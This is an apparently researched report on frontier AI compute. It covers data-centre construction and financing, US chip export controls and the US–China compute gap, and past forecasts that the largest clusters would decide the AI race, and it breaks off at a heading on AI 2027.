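Construction is comparatively fast. The sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to a gigawatt of total power, including projections for unfinished sites. Epoch AI assumes that a building takes about 150 days to go from a finished roof to working computers.

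### Abilene and Colossus 2

Two of the largest American sites had very different schedules. The table draws on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Colossus 2*, which reconstruct the building work from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Colossus 2, Memphis |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| First computers running | September 2025 | October 2025 |
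| IT power | 824 MW (November 2026) | 946 MW (June 2026) |
| Compute | 1.02 million H100e | 1.11 million H100e |
| Estimated cost | $31.2 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | SpaceXAI |
| Users | OpenAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |

Both costs are about $38 billion per gigawatt. But Epoch AI's cost estimates rise almost exactly in proportion to power at both sites, so the two figures are not independent evidence for that price. The owners' actual spending could be quite different.

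Colossus 2 had its first computers running within eight months of breaking ground, half the time Abilene took. Its builders started beside an existing building and installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. By late November 2026 the site had 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the most of any known AI data centre.

Even these projects ran late. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt of total power in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. Colossus 2 seems to have reached a gigawatt between April and June, and Abilene only around November, when its last two buildings opened. Oracle gave no date for those buildings, so Epoch AI estimated it from the pace of the earlier ones. A delay of a few months matters when a lead is only a few months long, but it is much shorter than the wait for a new grid connection.

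Well-known data centres supply less of a laboratory's compute than their publicity suggests. At the end of 2025, the Abilene campus had only two buildings running and supplied about 15 per cent of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's total capacity had roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

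### How Anthropic's suppliers helped it borrow

Anthropic had too short a financial history to borrow $50 billion cheaply on its own promise to repay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that investors instead lent to separate companies, which own the chips and buildings and repay the loans from long-term rent. Google and Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU chips, agreed to absorb much of the loss if the rent stopped.

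The larger part of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company created for this deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, along with Blackstone and several global banks. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, around $24 billion of it by summer 2027, so the debt grows roughly in line with the collateral.

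The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different claims on the money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Treasury yield plus 1 point | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $17 billion, all of that would go to the A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion. Broadcom would owe them the remaining $13 billion, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would be repaid in full without Broadcom's help, and the B lenders would get $2 billion. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so in this example the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks sold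 for less than $1 billion. Broadcom could also take over the lease.

The A2 lenders accepted 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 lenders also get their money back first. The support may have been worth more than that to Anthropic, because investors who lent $4.5 billion at 8.5 per cent might have refused to lend $34.5 billion on the same terms. Only 13 per cent of the money came without Broadcom's protection, so the deal is better evidence of lenders' confidence in Broadcom than in Anthropic.

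Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply their capacity to Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | IT capacity | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
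| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has to finish the buildings before Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The debt still pays 7.75 per cent, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche, probably because Google's support begins only with each lease and lenders bear some risk of construction delays. Working with several developers let Anthropic use their existing power connections and permits.

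The lenders were also betting on growth. If Anthropic repaid the chip debt in five equal yearly instalments at an average interest rate of 6 per cent, it would owe about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of its $9 billion annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but only about a sixth of the $47 billion it had reached by May 2026. Epoch AI says much of the financing came together in early 2026, before revenue jumped. But revenue more than tripled in the first quarter alone, so some lenders may have known about the jump when they committed. If so, they took less risk than they would have by lending against $9 billion of revenue.

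Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading laboratories' compute. The case supports this conclusion for a company with unusually fast revenue growth and suppliers that could afford to guarantee its debts, but it is much weaker evidence for a newcomer with neither.

### Whether large sites are a lasting barrier

The best argument that a lasting AI lead rests on compute is the amount of money a newcomer now needs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would struggle to fund spending on that scale from their own sales. The largest data centres also keep growing, and the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024,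 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Long contracts also take capacity off the market. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, warned that OpenAI was locking up premium supply and might leave Anthropic with lower-quality compute. Shortages make this worse for late buyers. Mantell and Stewart report estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in 2026. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes the race as one to corner a physical resource that is scarce at every stage from chip factories to the grid.

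No company has come close to cornering the supply of compute so far. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, and soon afterwards it rented Colossus 1 from a competitor. Oracle and SoftBank own the hardware at OpenAI's Stargate sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Companies that make or own chips earn more when several laboratories compete for their products, so they have little reason to help one customer shut out the others. Google, for example, guarantees rent on buildings for a laboratory that competes with its own.

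Lenders have similar incentives. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the Anthropic deal as the first in a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each completed deal gives later borrowers a standard contract and a market price, which makes it easier for a close rival to follow the leader. A small company may still find no supplier willing to guarantee its debts.

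The largest site has rarely stayed the largest for long. Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record for compute in August 2024 with 80,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, Amazon's site for Anthropic, Microsoft's in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus among the later record holders. When Abilene was planned, the largest site was less than a tenth of Abilene's eventual size, but Abilene ranked only second by compute when it was finished. Competitors can also learn of these projects early, because construction takes a year or more and satellite images show the chillers.

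Chips lose their value as a barrier even faster than buildings do. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the compute a laboratory buys today would cost a newcomer 46 per cent as much in three years and 27 per cent as much in five, when a lease like Anthropic's ends. Owners don't know how long their chips will be worth running, which greatly affects the cost of a site. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion in its standard case, but $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Rising rental prices in 2026 helped owners, since a shortage lets them keep earning money from old chips after better ones go on sale.

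Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, while a dollar spent on the facility adds 13 cents, mainly because the facility wears out more slowly. A company with a powered site can replace its chips every few years without queuing again for a grid connection. But AI laboratories often rent their sites from Oracle, Amazon or a developer such as TeraWulf, so the longest-lasting part of the barrier mostly protects the site owners.

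Large sites thus keep out companies that cannot raise tens of billions of dollars. They give much less protection against the handful that can.

### Limits on money, power and permits

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of world output. According to the IEA, five technology companies, investing mostly in data centres, now spend more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Between January and July 2026, Wall Street's consensus forecast for that year's AI capital spending rose from roughly $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

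The companies that build most of the sites can no longer pay for this growth out of their earnings. Epoch AI found from the financial filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that their combined capital spending is growing about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23 per cent. On these trends, spending overtook cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The ratio of spending to cash flow rises about 38 per cent a year (1.70/1.23), so one year after that point the five companies would need outside money or savings for 28 per cent of their capital spending, and after two years for 48 per cent. This simple extrapolation leaves out any extra revenue from the new data centres.

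Much of the outside money is debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside investors supplying about half. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that November, called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimates that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

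Guarantees like the one Broadcom gave on the loan in Anthropic's chip deal protect lenders better against the failure of a single laboratory than against a slump in the whole industry. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell generally, but the racks would then sell for less and Broadcom's chip sales would probably be falling too. Broadcom might owe billions just when its own income had dropped.

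Electricity and permits could slow construction even if credit stays cheap. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the growing number of planned data centres is straining planning and regulatory systems, delaying grid connections and other approvals. These delays make sites that already have permits and power more valuable, which helps companies that started early.

### Who could keep building if credit tightened

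Investors' confidence in AI was already unsteady in late 2026. In one week of November, the companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices partly recovered. If lenders became more cautious, companies with plenty of cash from other businesses would be best placed to keep building data centres.

Epoch AI's trend lines show capital spending overtaking operating cash flow around the first quarter of 2027 at Alphabet, around the third quarter of 2027 at Meta and in the third quarter of 2028 at Microsoft. Amazon was reaching that point in mid-2026, when its free cash flow over twelve months had fallen to $1.2 billion from about $26 billion a year earlier, and Oracle had already passed it. The Decoder reports that all of these companies except Oracle also hold large cash reserves. Alphabet has raised another $85 billion by selling shares. Among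 the companies with a leading laboratory, Google probably has the strongest position because it designs its own chips, has a large cash flow and could take back compute from outside customers as their contracts end.

Laboratories that rent are more exposed because they commit to years of payments before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 was about twice the annualised revenue it had reached by February, so it probably relies more on new investment than Anthropic does. It also depends on Oracle, which has the weakest cash flow of the five cloud companies, to own and maintain the chips at Abilene. Anthropic has signed commitments for its TPU debt, but much of the later growth that it and OpenAI plan still needs lenders.

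If a company defaulted on its data centre debt, creditors would take the racks of chips and sell or lease them to whoever could pay. Few companies could pay during a credit squeeze, so a downturn could give one or two rich companies a larger share of the world's compute than they could have bought during the boom.

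## Chip export controls and the US–China compute gap

Export controls are the clearest attempt to use law to preserve a compute advantage. A government can forbid chip sales to its rivals, while a company can only outbid its rivals until its money runs out. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese laboratories have still stayed within months of American ones, partly by renting American chips abroad.

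### From the 2022 ban to the rules in force

In October 2022, the US government banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The early controls had large gaps. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), errors in the 2022 specifications let Nvidia sell slightly altered chips to China, including the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. The government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024, but the plan had leaked in July. By the time the rule took effect, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory.

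In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could sell them before. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed applications case by case. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff.

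Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The American licensing policy remains in place.

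According to the same report, about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. If those sales included all the stored chips, the price would have been only $4,000 each, about a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's newer B300. Either most of the chips are not in that quarter's licensed sales or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

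The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts the renting of American chips in other countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to supply a significant volume of compute to Chinese companies. Officials will review applications case by case. Data centres that already supply such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States.

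Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies to remote access above a "total processing performance" of 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones. This measure is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak rate, that many chips could do about two-thirds of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would suit experiments better than a large training run.

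Congress may soon tighten the controls further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has passed a separate bill on remote access.

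### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimates in its study of Huawei's chip plans that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips, with more than six times the computing power per chip on average. Even at the extremes of the study's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the computing power of Huawei's output would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's entire 2026 output will provide less compute than OpenAI has at Abilene alone.

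Comparing Nvidia with Huawei only roughly indicates the gap between the US and China. Nvidia sells to customers around the world, Google designs its own chips, and Huawei has domestic competitors such as Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025. China also owns many foreign chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own.

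The gap in installed compute is therefore smaller than the gap in production. In a chart in the RAND commentary, the United States has 77 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 12 per cent, a ratio of about six to one, although the ratio in the text is roughly ten to one. Both figures date from spring 2025. As older chips wear out, the ratio should move closer to the gap in production unless China finds new ways to import chips.

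The gap between individual sites is similar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100e, roughly 7 per cent of what Colossus 2 had in June. Horinger's first building took 20 months from the start of land clearing to operation, compared with eight at Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

American licences could change these numbers faster than Chinese factories can. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produces that year, but more than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the sales would add some 3 million H100e, more than three times Huawei's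 output for 2026. If four Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre more than twice the size of Colossus 1.

### Why memory and fabrication limit Chinese output

An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies struggle to make enough of either.

Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the most advanced machines for this come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, has to build up fine patterns in several passes on older machines. It can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC fits into Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

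SMIC also has lower yields than TSMC. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced dies worked in 2025, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, a die of area A has none with probability e^(−DA). On this model, if half of all 665 mm² dies work, about 66 per cent of 400 mm² dies would. Huawei made this reduction in die size between its 910C and 950 chips, probably to get more working dies, but a smaller die holds fewer transistors.

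Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. Making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) requires stacking memory dies and connecting them through thousands of tiny wires, and China's leading memory company, CXMT, has only begun to do this in quantity. Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out during the year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower but more plentiful memory, and the rest stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

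Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. On that basis, Nvidia's lead is the product of its larger supply of usable HBM and the greater amount of compute it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | About 200× | About 100× |

China's memory supply is likely to grow quickly, but the total gap would only halve because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In 2028, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The gap in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for serving a model than for training it, would fall from 71-fold to 32-fold.

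### Heim's argument about total capacity

The compute researcher Lennart Heim argued in a RAND commentary that good Chinese models do not show that export controls have failed, because the controls limit a country's total computing capacity much more than they limit any single training run. A country with few chips can still put enough of them into one important model, but it can support fewer leading developers, test fewer ideas and serve fewer users. Heim thinks the number of AI workers a country can run across its economy may matter more than which country's best model scores higher.

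The size of recent training runs supports this argument. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming Moonshot used about as much text as a comparable Chinese developer. Chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s, running at 30 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate, could do that much computation in about a day. No one could wire all of Huawei's chips together for a single run, but a run of K3's size needs only a small part of even China's supply.

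Heim's argument could explain any result if it were judged only by the quality of the best models, so it needs another test. He also expected China to match American models during 2025, and Chinese models have fallen slightly short of that. Investment is a more direct test. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributes this mainly to China's lack of chips. Lower revenue in China could explain part of the difference. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, which is better evidence because it comes from a company that the controls affect.

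A shortage of total capacity could still lengthen China's lag in models over time. Experiments and other development work take most of a laboratory's R&D compute, so a country that has enough compute for the final training run may not have enough for all the work needed to make that run good.

### Smuggled chips and rented capacity

The strongest objection to the controls is that Chinese companies have obtained a lot of foreign compute despite them. In the largest known failure, TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND puts the dies' combined computing power at the equivalent of about a million H100s, more than Huawei will produce in 2026. Estimates of smuggled finished chips were much lower at the time, usually in the tens of thousands.

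Smuggling memory could get around the HBM shortage, but it would be hard to do on the necessary scale. In Epoch AI's extreme case for 2028, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output would then rise to about 11 million H100 equivalents, still 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Renting computing power was much easier, because export controls on physical chips did not cover remote access. Tang reports that Singapore-based Megaspeed sold computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad,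 but does not describe those signs.

A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies suggests how large this overseas market may be. Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. At $40,000 each, $44 billion would buy 1.1 million B300s, with roughly four times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. That probably overstates how much Chinese companies would have rented, because the revenue includes networking equipment and some of the lost buyers would have served other customers. But if a quarter of that computing power reflects Chinese demand, Chinese companies were about to gain as much compute abroad as from Huawei.

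These routes around the controls weaken the claim that the controls have already worked, but they also make it harder to judge controls by the past record. Chinese developers kept up while they could still rent the best American chips, so their results so far are weak evidence of how they would do without those chips.

### Chinese chipmakers and electricity

Critics also argue that the controls help China's chip industry by giving it a protected market. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia profits from selling there, but the argument has some support. Shares in CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker, rose almost 500 per cent on their first day of trading, and ByteDance has since signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei chips also find faults in Huawei's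 software, which the company can then fix, much as Nvidia improved its own software.

The demand that American export controls create for Chinese chips matters more if Chinese chipmakers lack customers than if they lack production capacity. At present they seem to lack capacity. Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the chips it could sell, so extra demand would do little to raise its output in 2026. Guaranteed demand may matter more in the 2030s, because it gives companies a reason to invest in memory plants and chipmaking machines that take years to develop. Beijing could also create much of this demand without American controls, as it did by keeping out H200s that Washington had approved.

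China's electricity supply may be another advantage. McGuire, who supports the controls, says China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation. This lets Chinese companies use less efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger gets about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Colossus 2 about 1,170, so Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same peak computing power.

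China's extra electricity does little to relieve its shortage of chips. Judging by the power needs of Horinger's current and planned buildings, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw only two to three gigawatts. The power advantage would become important if China could make ten times as many chips while American developers were still waiting for grid connections.

### Training and serving models on Chinese chips

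Until recently, Chinese developers mostly trained their models on Nvidia chips and used Chinese chips to serve them. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei chips but, according to Epoch AI, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

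DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions in private, and a transcript leaked online in July 2026. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused a planned funding round and that the leak had frustrated Liang, which suggests the transcript was at least broadly genuine. According to Cunningham's account of the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

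Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving models, because generating text often depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing power, and Huawei is closer to Nvidia in bandwidth. If they ran mostly the smaller V4 Flash model, the 16,000 chips could process an estimated 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, more than the 3 to 10 trillion that DeepSeek's paying customers probably use. The same chips could also do much of the post-training, since most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers. For large-scale pre-training, Cunningham estimates Nvidia's advantage per chip at eight to ten times. DeepSeek has not shown that it pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

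Better evidence of domestic training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives the training compute:

6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

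Meituan said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 such chips would need about 33 days to train LongCat, so Meituan's claim is plausible, although the company did not disclose how long the training run took. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

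A K3-sized training run on Huawei chips would also be possible, but slow. Cunningham estimates that it would take 50,000 of Huawei's new 950DT chips about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s would take about five. Including experiments and post-training, developing such a model might occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for three to six such projects if none were used to serve customers. China could therefore develop strong models on its own chips but support only a few developers at that level, which is consistent with Heim's argument.

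### What would close or widen the gap by 2030

Production figures will be a better guide to the compute gap than the scores of the best Chinese models. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China increases the amount of silicon it devotes to high-bandwidth memory about 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. That would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But Nvidia's output is on course to roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028. If that continued until 2030, Huawei's output would be about 3 to 4 per cent of Nvidia's, almost exactly the same percentage as now.

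The gap could therefore narrow even if Chinese factories do no better than expected. A shortage of credit or electricity in the United States would narrow it by slowing the growth of American compute. Large sales of American chips to China would also narrow it, as McGuire's H200 estimate shows.

The two technical developments in China that would matter most are a domestic machine for advanced lithography, the printing of fine circuits, and LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack layers of logic so that older machines can fit more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI does not expect the lithography machine to be in use until after 2030. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding should arrive in 2030, but Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process. If Huawei shipped working LogicFolding chips early and in large numbers, current forecasts would be too pessimistic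 about China. Continued reliance on smuggled HBM, or further delays at sites like Horinger, would suggest that the gap is widening.

The November rule will provide an earlier test. From 17 February 2027, overseas data centres will need licences to keep supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. If the best Chinese models fall further behind over the following year, rented American chips were probably an important reason they had kept up. If they don't, either Chinese developers can manage with much less compute than US officials assume, or they have found another way to get it.

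## Forecasts that the largest clusters would decide the race

The idea that the largest clusters will decide the AI race combines three forecasts: that clusters will reach a certain size by a certain date, that larger clusters will produce better models, and that the owner of the largest cluster will lead. Forecasts of size have been very accurate so far, and more training compute has usually meant a better model. But owning the largest cluster has not reliably led to the best models, and the two best-known works on the subject, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, never quite predict that it would.

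### Sutton and Gwern on scale

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and Sutton found similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation, which soon gives researchers much better computers than the ones they designed for. Cheaper computation helps every laboratory that chooses the right methods, and the essay doesn't discuss whether the laboratory with the most computers will stay ahead.

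The pseudonymous writer Gwern applied similar reasoning to language models after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In its strong form, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) holds that once developers have a suitable architecture, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern made a numerical estimate with a formula from OpenAI:

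prediction error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would reduce the error to 1.24. GPT-4.5 probably used about that much, but developers no longer publish their models' errors, so outsiders cannot check the predicted error.

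Gwern did not think hardware would determine who led. Google Brain and DeepMind had the computers, money and staff to match GPT-3, and in Gwern's view lacked only the conviction that scaling would work. OpenAI's advantage was therefore closer to an idea than to hardware, and the idea spread. Gwern had thought an arms race unlikely, but *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, reports that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that both Google laboratories were prioritising scaling.

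### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. One chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, assumes that the largest training clusters will grow by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2×, each year:

| Year | H100e | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
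| About 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| About 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| About 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| About 2030 | 100 million | More than $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner started from the cluster of roughly 25,000 older Nvidia chips on which OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. He assumed throughout that each H100e would need one kilowatt, and that the compute a dollar buys would increase by about 35 per cent a year. He called the results back-of-the-envelope calculations. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity production, which he thought natural gas could supply with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. He expected total investment in AI to grow more slowly than the largest clusters, doubling each year from $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion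 in 2030.

Despite these numbers, Aschenbrenner argued in *Lock Down the Labs* that within a few years secret methods would be a more important American advantage than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. Laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, so he expected wide gaps to open among a few American ones, and between them and both China and open models, unless their secrets leaked. By comparison, he thought chip export controls raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold. *The Free World Must Prevail* adds that China might well build larger clusters than the United States, because in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the entire American grid. The essays therefore revive the older expectation that a secret idea would decide the race, though using it would require very large clusters.

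### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

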